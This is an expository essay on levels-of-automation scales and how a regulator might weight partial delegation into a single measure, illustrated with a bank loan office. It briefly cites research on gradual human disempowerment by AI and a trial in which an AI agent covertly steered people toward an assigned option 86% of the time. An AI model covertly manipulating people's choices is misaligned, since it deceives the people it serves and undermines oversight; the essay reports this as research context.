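# Levels-of-automation scales as graded measures of delegation

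## Partial automation and the number a regulator would want

A levels-of-automation scale is a numbered list of ways to divide a task between a person and a machine. At one end the person does everything, at the other the machine does, and in between they share the work. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have written such scales since the 1970s, mainly to help engineers decide how much of a job a control system should take over. Three are especially well known. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published ten levels in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the idea in 2000 by giving each stage of a task its own level. SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, defines six levels of driving automation in its J3016 standard.

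*Delegation* means handing a machine some part of making or carrying out a decision. A *level of automation* is a numbered category that says who does what in a task, and partial automation covers every level between the two ends of the scale. The scales grade one task at a time, but a regulator would more likely want to know how much decision-making people have handed to machines in total across a bank, an industry or a country.

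Early work on the subject left little room for partial automation. In 1951 a group of American psychologists under Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed eleven things that either people or the machines of the day did better. They judged machines better at fast, accurate deductive reasoning, for example, and people better at inductive reasoning. Read literally, the lists assign each function entirely to whichever performs it better. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes this either-or allocation as the traditional approach, to which researchers later added intermediate levels to keep the human operator involved.

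### A loan office with 1,000 applications

Suppose a bank's loan office handles 1,000 applications in a month. Software decides 300 of them alone, scoring the applicant, approving or refusing the loan, and sending the letter. For another 500, the software recommends a decision, and a loan officer sees the recommendation before deciding. Officers decide the remaining 200 from the file, without a recommendation.

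The office has delegated 30% of its lending if we count only the decisions that no human took part in, and 80% if we count every decision in which software had a part. Both counts are correct, but each misses a change that most people would call more delegation. If the bank started giving officers a recommendation on the 200 hand-decided files, the first figure would stay at 30%. If it took the officers off the 500 assisted cases and let the software decide, the second would stay at 80%.

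The obvious fix is to give the middle group partial credit. With a weight of one half, the 500 assisted decisions count as 250, and the office has delegated 550 decisions out of 1,000, or 55%. Both of the changes just described now raise the figure, the first to 65% and the second to 80%.

In general form the calculation is

D = Σ v·w(level) / Σ v

where v is the size of a decision, w(level) is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the level of automation, and Σ means adding up over all the decisions. The upper sum is a *weighted delegation quantity*, a total in which each decision counts by its size times its weight. Dividing by the lower sum turns it into a share. For the loan office, with every application counting as one, D = (300 × 1 + 500 × 0.5 + 200 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.55.

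An all-or-nothing count is the same formula with every weight set to 0 or 1, so people who prefer it to avoid arbitrary weights are still choosing weights. For this office, D = 0.3 + 0.5w, where w is the middle weight. D is therefore 30% if w is 0 and 80% if w is 1, and each increase of 0.1 in w adds five percentage points.

The choice of v matters as much. Suppose the small loans that the software handles alone average $5,000, the assisted cases $20,000 and the hand-decided ones $100,000. The totals are $1.5 million, $10 million and $20 million. If v is the amount applied for, D drops from 55% to about 21%, and the two all-or-nothing counts become roughly 5% and 37%, although the office works exactly as before. A regulator worried about large losses might prefer to weight applications by money, and one worried about how banks treat ordinary applicants might prefer to count them equally.

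The right weight for the middle group, whether 0.5 or another figure, depends partly on what the officers do with the recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "automation bias", a tendency in some settings to rely too heavily on AI outputs and to discount evidence against them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that researchers had covertly assigned their AI agent to favour. Turning this result into a weight would also require knowing how often people pick that option unaided. Still, the same formal arrangement can leave the bank close to the 80% figure if officers sign whatever the software proposes, or close to 30% if they read the file first and rarely change their minds after seeing the recommendation.

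Similar graded weights already appear in work on management. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that organisations rarely have to accept or reject an AI recommendation outright, and gives them a delegation weight α between 0 and 1. The firm acts on α times the AI's recommendation plus (1 − α) times the recommendation of an independently validated process. If the AI proposes a credit limit of $10,000, the other process proposes $6,000 and α is 0.5, the customer gets $8,000. This weight only partly resembles w, because a manager sets α to produce a blended figure, whereas w is meant to describe an existing division of labour. Blending also doesn't work for a yes-or-no decision on a loan, which has no intermediate value.

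### Who would use the number

Most of the demand for such a measure comes from a worry that people will lose influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. In the paper's account, economies, states and cultures serve human wants partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human labour and thought. AI that supplies the labour and thought removes that need and makes votes, strikes and consumer choices less effective. For instance, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Competition adds to the problem, since a firm that keeps close human oversight would tend to fall behind one that gives it up. Loss of influence over one institution also spreads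 to others, because economic power can buy political and cultural influence.

This scenario has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines it together with a related one and says that such accounts share the assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. A measure of delegation could not settle the dispute by itself, because D can be high even when the loss of influence is small. For example, a bank may hand over most of its individual lending decisions but keep firm control of the lending rules. But the argument begins with people handing over decisions, and D would show whether and how fast they were doing it.

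Kulveit and colleagues list remedies that include requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI autonomy in particular domains, and taxing AI-generated revenue progressively. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps. Each gives up some economic value, and the more it gives up, the stronger companies' incentive to evade it. Countries that adopt such measures may also lose ground to those that do not. The risk of evasion matters when choosing what to measure. If a cap applied only to decisions that software makes alone, the loan office could comply by putting an officer's signature on each of its 300 automatic decisions. Some existing laws draw roughly this line between automated decisions and decisions a person signs.

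For monitoring, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the AI share of GDP, the scale of unsupervised AI spending and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make "primarily". The last of these is closest to D, but it counts each decision fully or not at all, so the 500 assisted loans would all be included or all be excluded. The paper lists as an open research question how to tell beneficial AI assistance from the displacement of human influence, which is roughly the question of how much weight the middle group deserves.

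Other proposals to limit or slow the handover also lack a graded total. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) proposes that governments keep the speed of AI deployment below an "explosive threshold" in its model of the economy. The proposal addresses worker displacement and does not consider how people and machines divide a decision. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that policymakers may have to decide whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research. Their fourteen metrics include a survey of how staff use AI in high-stakes decisions and a list of the actions that AI systems may take under different degrees of human approval, including none. The list is graded, but they do not combine its entries into a total, and they advise reading several metrics together because no single one tracks automation perfectly.

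*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues for measurement in military settings because human control may shrink in steps too subtle to notice until people have already ceded authority, and researchers still need a formal framework that defines the process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does offer a number, which grades effective human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). The paper presents the number as conceptual shorthand. It represents the influence people retain, which can differ from the amount they delegate, as the bank with firm lending rules shows.

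The closest thing to a working graded measure comes from the study of AI companies. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing; at 1, it is occasionally convenient; at 2, it assists while a human leads; at 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction; at 4, it leads while a human supervises and approves; at 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and hopes an improved version could yield a metric to follow over time.

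*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since applied this scale to research at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude models assign the levels, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). As of August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work (level 4), over 90% was at "collaborates" (level 3) or above, and no measured part was fully autonomous (level 5). The share of its research that Anthropic has delegated is therefore 26%, over 90% or zero, depending on which level is the threshold for delegation.

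Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to go further and report a level for every category of task, because an aggregate can hide a closed loop. People may take some part in most of a company's work while AI leads every task in one line of research. They also want companies to flag any such line separately. D can hide this too. A bank with an overall D of 55% might have one branch in which software decides everything, and a regulator who saw only the total would not know. The existing proposals thus contain levels, shares above a given level and a notional score for human influence, but none of them adds up decisions by size and weight.

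### Four types of scale

Whether anyone could do that addition depends on what the numbers on a scale mean. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four types by how much information their numbers carry.

On a *nominal* scale the numbers are only names. A player wearing shirt number 10 does not have more of anything than one wearing number 5. One can count how many players wear each number, but an average shirt number is meaningless.

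An *ordinal* scale adds an order but leaves the size of the steps unknown. Finishing places in a race show who beat whom, but the gap between first and second may have been a tenth of a second and the gap between second and third a minute. Stevens's own examples, listed in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, include the hardness of minerals. A median, the middle value in the order, makes sense on such a scale, but an average assumes distances that the scale does not provide.

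Temperature in degrees Celsius is an *interval* scale. The step from 10 to 15 degrees is as large as the step from 15 to 20, so a week's average temperature is meaningful. But zero is just the point at which water freezes, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10.

On a *ratio* scale, such as length, a count of objects or a sum of money, zero means none of the thing being measured, and four metres is twice as long as two metres.

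Not all statisticians accept these types as a guide to practice. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that people who use them, particularly to design statistical software, overlook old criticisms of the scheme and decades of later work on data analysis. This is a serious objection to using the types as rules for choosing statistical methods, but it does less to weaken the simpler point that knowing the order of two things is not enough to know how far apart they are.

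The formula for D mixes these types. The sizes v, whether counts of applications or amounts of money, lie on a ratio scale. D will be read as a ratio too, since a regulator who sees one bank at 60% and another at 30% will conclude that the first has delegated twice as much. The weights have to support that conclusion, but the loan office's three arrangements (by hand, with a recommendation, and by software alone) are only ordered. The weight of 0.5 was an assumption, and whether the levels on any published scale could supply a better one is a separate question.

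## Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The ten levels come from Sheridan and Verplank's 188-page technical report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The report reviewed what engineers then knew about controlling a teleoperator, a vehicle with sensors and mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank worked at MIT. The US Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's studies, according to a Naval Ocean Systems Center report on its own undersea manipulator.

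Partial automation suited this work because human divers were reaching their depth limits and nobody could yet build a robot that would do one-off jobs on the seabed by itself. But a computer could take over parts of a job. For example, an operator could guide a mechanical arm once through taking a nut off a bolt, save the movements, and have the computer repeat them on the next nut. Sheridan and Verplank studied this arrangement, which they called supervisory control, in which a person gives instructions and watches while the computer acts alone for short periods. Their list of levels set out the choices open to a designer of such a system. *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years* traces earlier lists of this kind back to the end of the 1950s.

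### One loan at each level

Suppose a customer asks a bank for a $20,000 loan. At the ten levels of the 1978 table, a loan officer and the bank's software would divide the decision as follows.

| Level | Who does what | The loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does everything up to handing the chosen action to the computer to carry out | The officer reads the file and decides; the software pays out the money |
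| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The software lists four: refuse, lend $20,000, lend $15,000, ask for a guarantor. The officer picks one |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the human can ignore | The officer sees the same list, with "lend $15,000" marked as recommended |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not take | The software proposes only "lend $15,000"; the officer enters that decision or does something else |
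| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The software prepares a $15,000 loan and pays it once the officer clicks "approve" |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it | The software will pay at 5 p.m. tomorrow unless the officer cancels |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did | The software pays and sends the officer a notice |
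| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked | The software pays; the officer can look up the case |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the human | The software pays and alerts the officer only to loans that it classes as unusual |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to tell the human | The software picks which customers to offer loans to, makes the offers, and alerts the officer or not |

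### The shorter list of 2000

Most later work cites a shorter list that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens printed in 2000, often crediting it to Sheridan and Verplank (1978). In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, Shneiderman (2020) takes his summary of the "Sheridan-Verplank levels" from the 2000 article. The newer list also has ten levels and is so similar to the older one that readers can easily miss the differences.

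At level 1, the lowest level of the 1978 scale, the computer still carried out the action, as it had to if the arm was on the seabed and the operator was on a ship. At level 1 of the 2000 version, the human makes every decision and takes every action without any help. A loan that an officer approves and software pays out is therefore at level 1 on the 1978 scale but has no exact place on the 2000 version.

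The 2000 version also changed the levels of advice. The computer offers a complete set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. Narrowing the options in steps is a useful addition, but the scale no longer includes the 1978 arrangement in which the human sees the options and a recommendation together. An officer who can compare "lend $15,000" with three alternatives is better able to reject it than one who sees only that recommendation.

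At level 6, the human had "plenty of time" to stop the computer in the 1978 table but has a restricted time to veto it in the 2000 version. At level 10, the 1978 computer decided whether the job needed doing at all, whereas the 2000 one decides everything and ignores the human. The 1978 wording makes it explicit that the computer can start a task nobody asked for, which the 2000 wording only implies.

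The shorter 2000 list also gives only a phrase for each level, without showing how the levels were built. Kaber and Endsley (1997) explain in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* that Sheridan and Verplank built them by assigning five functions to the human or the computer: getting the options, selecting one, approving it, starting the action and telling the human about it. With these functions listed, a reader can check which ones are reassigned from one level to the next.

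The table of ten levels is titled "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection". MITRE, an American research organisation, cites that title in a paper on aviation. Selection is only one of the four stages of a task in the original proposal, so applying the ten levels to a whole system goes beyond what was proposed.

Other versions are also in use. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, a reference page for oil and gas engineers, gives a "revised" Sheridan and Verplank scale with eight levels. Its level 8 is full autonomy, whereas level 8 on the ten-point lists still requires the computer to tell a person what it did if asked. A bank that reported "level 8" to a regulator would therefore have to say which version it was using.

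### What changes at each step

At level 1 the officer generates the options, and at level 2 the computer does. The officer no longer has to think of asking for a guarantor, because the computer lists that option, but may also stop considering options the computer leaves out.

Levels 2 to 4 differ only in the advice the computer gives. On the 2000 list it narrows the options further at each level, while on the 1978 list it adds a recommendation at level 3 and presents only the recommended action at level 4. At all three levels the officer makes the final choice and can reject everything the computer proposes.

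Levels 4 and 5 differ in who starts the action. The difference could be large on the seabed, where an operator at level 4 might have to steer the arm through the whole movement. At a desk there is almost no difference, because the officer reads "lend $15,000" and either types it in (level 4) or clicks "approve" (level 5).

At level 5 the software acts only if the officer approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the officer objects before a delay runs out. If the officer is ill for a week, no loans go out at level 5, but all of them do at level 6. How much power the officer has at level 6 depends on the length of the delay, which the level number does not record. The 2000 list puts a system that allows a day, which is enough time to read the file, at the same level as one that allows ten seconds, which is not.

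At level 7, people can no longer stop the action beforehand. The software does the same work with the same freedom at levels 7 to 9, and only the reporting varies. It always reports at level 7, reports on request at level 8, and reports when it determines that a report is due at level 9. If the bank switched off the automatic notices for its 300 software-decided loans but let officers look the cases up, those loans would move from level 7 to level 8. A regulator who tracked levels would record more automation, although the software was making the same decisions as before.

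Less reporting can weaken people's control over later decisions, because an officer who never hears about bad loans cannot have the software corrected. But the order of the levels is a poor guide to how much people know. Level 9 ranks above level 8 because the computer controls the reporting, not because the officers know less. Officers who may ask about any loan (level 8) learn nothing if they never ask, while officers who receive well-chosen alerts (level 9) at least hear about the unusual cases.

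In the 1978 version, level 10 is the first at which the software also decides whether there is a job to do. Up to level 9, somebody has given it a job, such as processing an application.

A single number from 1 to 10 therefore represents at least four variables: advice, permission, reporting and initiative. The scale varies them roughly one at a time, starting on the next when the previous one reaches its limit, but real systems need not follow that order.

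### Arrangements that do not fit

Banks use software that freezes a customer's card when the spending looks fraudulent. If the software asks nobody first and always notifies an officer afterwards, the nearest level is 7, even if the officer can lift the freeze with one click. Software that wires $20,000 abroad and then sends a notice is also at level 7, though the money may be impossible to recover by the time the officer reads the notice. The scale does not measure reversibility. Level 6 fits the card software less well, even if the undo button is treated as a late veto, because a level 6 veto comes before any harm, and a customer with a frozen card may already have been unable to pay for a hotel room.

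Software can also need permission to act without having to report what it did. An officer might approve a repayment plan and never learn whether the software followed it. This arrangement combines the consent of level 5 with the reporting of level 8 or 9.

The levels also don't account for timing. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, quote a distinction from the 1978 report. Human and computer *share* control when they work on the same task at the same time, and *trade* it when they do so at different times. Some cars share control of the steering with the driver. A motor applies a gentle force to the wheel to keep the car in its lane, and the driver can feel it and push against it. Both forces together determine the car's path, so the computer never proposes an action for the driver to approve. Traded control fits the levels better,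 but only if one grades each period separately, because a bank whose officers decide by day and whose software decides at night has no single level.

Sheridan (2011) later set out to sharpen the distinction between the level of automation and "allocation authority", the power to determine who does what. Two banks may both usually run at level 5, but if one lets its software switch itself to level 7 on busy days, it has also delegated the choice of level, which its usual level does not show. *The 4D LINT model of function allocation*, written about vehicles, calls the 1978 dimension useful and adds others: whether control is local or remote, how many agents exercise it, and how the arrangement adapts over time.

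### Endsley and Kaber's four functions

Mica Endsley and David Kaber dealt with part of the problem by listing the functions separately. They had piloting, air traffic control, manufacturing and teleoperation in mind. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* presents their full taxonomy and reports an experiment on it. The taxonomy has four functions: monitoring displays to see what state the system is in, generating options or strategies, selecting one, and implementing it. Kaber and Endsley tabulate whether the human, the computer or both perform each function at each of ten levels.

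| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
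| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

This is more informative than a single number. It shows that in three of the four columns the computer's part does not grow steadily, which the 1978 numbering conceals. The computer implements alone at level 3, shares implementing with the human at level 4, and implements alone again at level 5. Between levels 6 and 7, the human regains sole charge of selecting but loses any part in generating. Between levels 7 and 8, the human regains a part in generating and loses selecting altogether.

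At level 7, the bank's software draws up a list of possible loans, and the officer must choose from it. At level 8, the officer can add to the list, but the software chooses. Which level delegates more depends on the software's lists. If they are long and varied, choosing from them is a greater power than drawing them up, so level 8 delegates more. If they contain one reasonable loan and three absurd ones, the software at level 7 has in effect already chosen.

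The table does not settle such cases. Suppose one level counts as clearly more automated than another only if the computer's part is at least as large in every column and larger in at least one. Of the 45 pairs of levels, 42 pass this test. The exceptions are levels 3 and 4, 6 and 7, and 7 and 8, where the order depends on a judgement about which function matters more.

Each of the four functions has three possible performers, which gives 81 combinations, and the taxonomy uses ten of them. Some of the others are ordinary, though many would be pointless. Suppose the software alone generates the options and picks a loan, the officer approves or rejects the pick, and the software pays. If approving counts as taking part in the selection, then the computer generates the options, both select, and the computer implements the choice. No level has that combination. Level 6 comes closest, but there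 the human also helps to generate the options.

The taxonomy also has no column for consent or veto, or for telling the human afterwards, all of which Sheridan and Verplank had recorded. A regulator who cared mainly about whether a person must approve a loan before it goes out would find the answer more easily in the older scale.

### Shneiderman's second axis

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to using a single scale from full human control to full automation because he thinks it teaches designers that they must give up some of one to get more of the other. He counts his own textbook among those that repeated the idea. He proposes two axes, one for automation and one for human control, so that a system can be high on both.

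His examples occupy all four corners of the resulting square. Airbags and pacemakers have much automation and little human control, because they must act before anyone could intervene. Piano playing and cycling are the reverse, and people like them that way. A mousetrap is low on both. He most wants designers to aim for the corner that is high on both, which suits complex and poorly understood tasks. He also mentions surgical robots, whose automation lets surgeons make finer incisions than they could unaided.

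He also warns against extremes on either axis. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that its manual did not describe and that pilots were not trained to override. Too much human control can also kill, so jet engines have interlocks that prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the landing gear registers that the aircraft is on the ground.

A defender of the scale can reply that it grades one decision at a time, while most systems that are high on both axes involve several decisions. A camera may set focus and exposure without asking, at level 7 or above, while the photographer decides at level 1 what to photograph and when. The camera is then highly automated and also under a high degree of human control, but each decision can still be placed on the scale. For a single decision, there is often a real trade-off between automation and human control, since the software either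 needs the officer's approval to pay out a loan or does not. The reply works less well for the surgical robot, because the surgeon's hand and the machine both shape the same cut, so there are no separate decisions to grade.

The 1978 report gives little support for Shneiderman's further interpretation of the list as a ladder with full autonomy as the goal. The report is largely about people supervising partly autonomous machines, and a list can include level 10 without recommending it. Sheridan has claimed little for the levels. In 2000, in a remark that Shneiderman quotes, he expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken them. In a later commentary, covered by EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he doubted that dividing work between people and machines could be made into a science. These limited claims are a defense of the list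 as a design aid, but they don't help a regulator who wants to calculate with the numbers.

Two axes would not give the regulator a total either. Shneiderman illustrates his square with examples and gives no procedure for scoring a system on either axis. The objection still affects what the regulator should count, since a measure that counts only loans leaves out the control that people keep by setting the lending rules. The regulator could count setting the rules as a decision made by people, with a weight of 0, but would then have to give it a size. The 300 loans that software decides alone each have a weight of 1. If the rules behind them count as one more decision, D for this part of the bank is 300/301, or nearly 100%. If the rules count as much as all 300 loans together, D is 300/600, or 50%.

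## Separate levels for four stages of a task

The ten-level list grades how someone chooses an action but not how they learn about the case, so it can put two banks at the same low level even if they delegate very different amounts of work. For example, an officer might make every lending decision at both banks, but at one the officer reads the whole file, while at the other software picks the documents, estimates the risk of default and shows the officer a one-page summary.

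*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions that a machine can take over into four broad *stages*: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has a *profile* of four levels instead of a single number. In a loan office, the two ends of the range might look like this:

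| Stage | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Software fetches a credit record when the officer asks for it | Software decides which records to obtain and leaves out those it ranks as irrelevant |
| Analysing information | Software works out debt payments as a share of income | Software combines the whole file into a probability of default |
| Choosing an action | Software lists the loans that the bank's rules allow | Software settles on $15,000 over five years without asking the officer |
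| Carrying out the action | Software fills in a letter, which the officer checks and sends | Software sends the letter and transfers the money |

The stages come from a psychological account of how people handle information, so automation at each stage assists or replaces a particular human ability. For instance, software that filters records partly replaces the officer's attention.

The same division fits other kinds of work. In a hospital, software may flag an abnormal reading, combine symptoms into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or run the pump that delivers a drug. The hospital can automate some of these steps and not others. Software may make the diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment to the doctor, or the doctor may make the diagnosis alone and enter it into software that picks the treatment.

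But the stages are not wholly independent. Software at level 6 or above on the ten-level list acts on its own choices, so it must be highly automated at the carrying-out stage too. The acquiring, analysing and carrying-out stages have no agreed list of levels. A regulator who wanted a number for each would have to write those lists, and level 8 for acquiring information might mean less automation than level 8 for choosing.

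### How a designer would set the levels

Parasuraman and colleagues present the model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. A designer proposes a level for each stage and first considers how it would affect the people who will work with the system. These effects come first because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can require new coordination from them.

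The primary criteria are workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Workload is the mental effort the job requires. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in the system they supervise and what will happen next. People become complacent when they stop checking a machine that is usually right, and they lose skill when they no longer practise what the machine does for them. The secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. If a proposed level does badly on any of these, the designer changes it and checks again.

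Suppose the bank first proposes level 7 at every stage, so that software handles each application and tells an officer afterwards. Workload falls sharply, but officers no longer know what kind of loans the bank is making. The bank lowers the choosing stage to level 4, so that the software only proposes a loan. In a trial, officers accept nearly every proposal, so the bank lowers that stage to level 3, where the software offers a few loans to compare. To preserve the officers' skill, the bank also gives each of them some files a month to handle without the software.

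The secondary criteria may then lead the bank to treat small and large loans differently. If the software makes a bad choice in one case out of 200 and a bad choice on a small loan costs $4,000, the expected cost is $20 per loan. An officer's review that costs $30 is not worth paying for, even if it would catch every error. On large loans, where a bad choice might cost $80,000, the expected cost is $400, so the review is worth paying for. The bank would then have one profile for small loans and another for large ones, so a regulator would have to collect profiles by type of decision rather than by company.

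The procedure requires designers to know a good deal about how people respond to each level. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that designers will ever know enough. They cite a 1985 review by Price, who observed that methods for dividing work between people and machines assume the availability of large amounts of human performance data, fitted to the conditions of each new design. Price thought such data would probably never exist, and Jamieson and Skraaning think events have proved him right.

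Researchers have behavioural, physiological and questionnaire measures of situation awareness and workload, so other critics go too far when they dismiss both as everyday notions that no experiment could refute. The criteria often conflict, which is a harder problem for the designer. A change that halves the officers' workload may also leave them knowing less about the loans, and the procedure provides no way to weigh one effect against the other. "Objective" is therefore too strong a word for the result, although the procedure does make designers consider effects they might otherwise ignore.

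### Degree of automation

Wickens and other researchers later merged stage and level into a single ordering, the *degree of automation*. It rests on three rules, which apply when everything else is equal:

- A higher level at the same stage counts as more automation.
- Automation of a later stage counts as more than automation of an earlier stage at the same level.
- A combination of higher levels and more automated stages also counts as more.

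The rule about later stages is the least obvious of the three. It often makes no difference in practice, because software that chooses a loan has usually also gathered and analysed the information. Almost anyone would say that such software does more than software that only analyses, since it automates more stages. The rule matters when the earlier stages are still manual, as with the doctor who makes a diagnosis and lets software pick the treatment.

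One argument for the rule is that choosing requires values as well as facts, so delegating a choice can also mean delegating a judgement about what matters. Air traffic software can analyse flight paths and warn that two aircraft are on a collision course, or it can choose a response and advise one of them to climb. The warning is either right or wrong, but the advice also depends on the relative importance of delay, fuel and risk, which the software may be designed to weigh differently from the controller.

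There is also a case against the rule. People can choose only from what they know, and software that acquires information can determine most of that. If it leaves out records that favour an applicant, the officer will refuse the loan and believe the decision was entirely human. A regulator who feared this kind of influence might well want to give the early stages more weight.

The rule cannot rank a system that is highly automated at an early stage against one that is moderately automated at a later stage, because the first has the higher level and the second has the later stage. Wickens and his co-workers left such pairs unranked. Ranking them would take an interval or ratio scale for both stages and levels, and they had no confidence that anyone could build one. Degree of automation is thus an ordinal measure. That was enough for a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, none of which compared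 such a pair. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the relevance of the meta-analysis's results to complex workplaces.

### Systems X and Y

A regulator would often see such pairs. Suppose every stage had a list of ten levels, and two banks used the following systems.

| | Acquiring | Analysing | Choosing | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
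| System X | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| System Y | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

At the bank with system X, software collects the records and estimates the risk with almost no human help. It then lists every loan the rules allow, and the officer picks one, writes the letter and makes the transfer. At the bank with system Y, the officer studies the applicant with modest help from software and enters an assessment. The software uses the assessment to choose a loan, gives the officer a short time to veto it, then pays out the money and reports the payment.

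X has the higher level at the first two stages and Y at the last two, so the profiles alone do not show which system involves more delegation overall. To get a single figure, the regulator has to give each stage a weight, multiply each level by its stage's weight, and add the four results.

| Weights (acquiring, analysing, choosing, carrying out) | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |
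| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 2.7 | 5.8 |

With equal weights, Y scores slightly higher than X. With most of the weight on the early stages, X leads by 2.6, and with most of it on the late stages, Y leads by 3.1. If the weight within each half is split evenly, X overtakes Y when the two early stages together receive about 53% of the total. Two regulators who disagreed only about whether that share should be 50% or 55% would therefore rank the banks differently.

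The rule that later stages count for more would settle this case if the regulator also treated the levels as evenly spaced. Write a, b, c and d for the four weights in order. Y's score minus X's is then

6d − 5a + 4(c − b)

If the weights never fall from one stage to the next, d is at least as large as a, and c is at least as large as b. The result is then always positive, and Y leads by at least 0.25. The ranking follows from assumptions about the stages and the spacing of levels, neither of which comes from observing the banks.

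The stage weights also affect D, the share of its decisions that a bank has delegated. Suppose that the level weights rise in equal steps from 0 at level 1 to 1 at level 10, and that a bank replaces system X with system Y for all its loans. With equal stage weights, D rises from 39% to 42%, and the regulator would conclude that the bank had delegated slightly more. With stage weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, D falls from 59% to 30%, and the regulator would conclude that the bank had taken back about half of what it had delegated.

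Pairs like X and Y are common among the possible profiles. Four stages with ten levels each give 10,000 profiles, and for two different profiles picked at random, the chance that one is at least as high as the other at every stage is only about 18%. Real systems are not random, and such pairs are probably more common among systems whose designers automated the early stages first and added the later ones. Still, the profiles are only partially ordered, whereas a regulator who used a single total would always get a ranking, even for the 82% of random pairs that a stage-by-stage comparison leaves unranked.

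Any total has a further problem because the stages overlap. Suppose the bank with system Y has officers make the payments themselves. The carrying-out stage falls from 7 to 1, and the choosing stage has to fall from 6 to 4, because the software can now only propose a loan. With equal weights, the score drops from 4.75 to 2.75. A quarter of that drop comes from the choosing stage, although the software still picks the same loan as before. The officers now approve the loans and make the payments, and the total counts part of this change twice.

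A more cautious regulator could calculate D separately for each stage and report an overall rise only when at least one of the four figures had gone up and none had gone down. This method needs no stage weights, though it still needs weights for the levels. But it would give no overall verdict in cases such as the switch from X to Y.

### Whether work comes in four stages

The profile assumes that one can tell the stages apart, which is often difficult in real work. A loan officer who sees an odd payslip while analysing a file goes back for more documents. An experienced officer may recognise a familiar kind of application and decide at once, with little analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which would explain why the models' predictions often fail there.

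Loops are less of a problem than skipped stages. The four stages are classes of function, which need not each occur once and in order, so software that fetches documents twice is acquiring information both times. A skipped stage has no proper level, because neither the officer nor the software performs it. A regulator could leave that stage out, but would then have to spread its weight over the other three.

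The border between analysing and choosing is harder to defend. In principle, an analysis, such as a collision warning, can be right or wrong, whereas a choice, such as advice to climb, depends on values. Suppose the software's analysis puts an applicant's chance of default at 8%, and the bank would earn $2,000 if the customer repays and lose $18,000 if not. The expected result is 0.92 × $2,000 − 0.08 × $18,000, a gain of $400, so the bank should lend. Whether to count the harm that a default does to the borrower is part of the choice. If the bank counts that harm as $10,000, the same estimate gives an expected loss of $400, and it should refuse.

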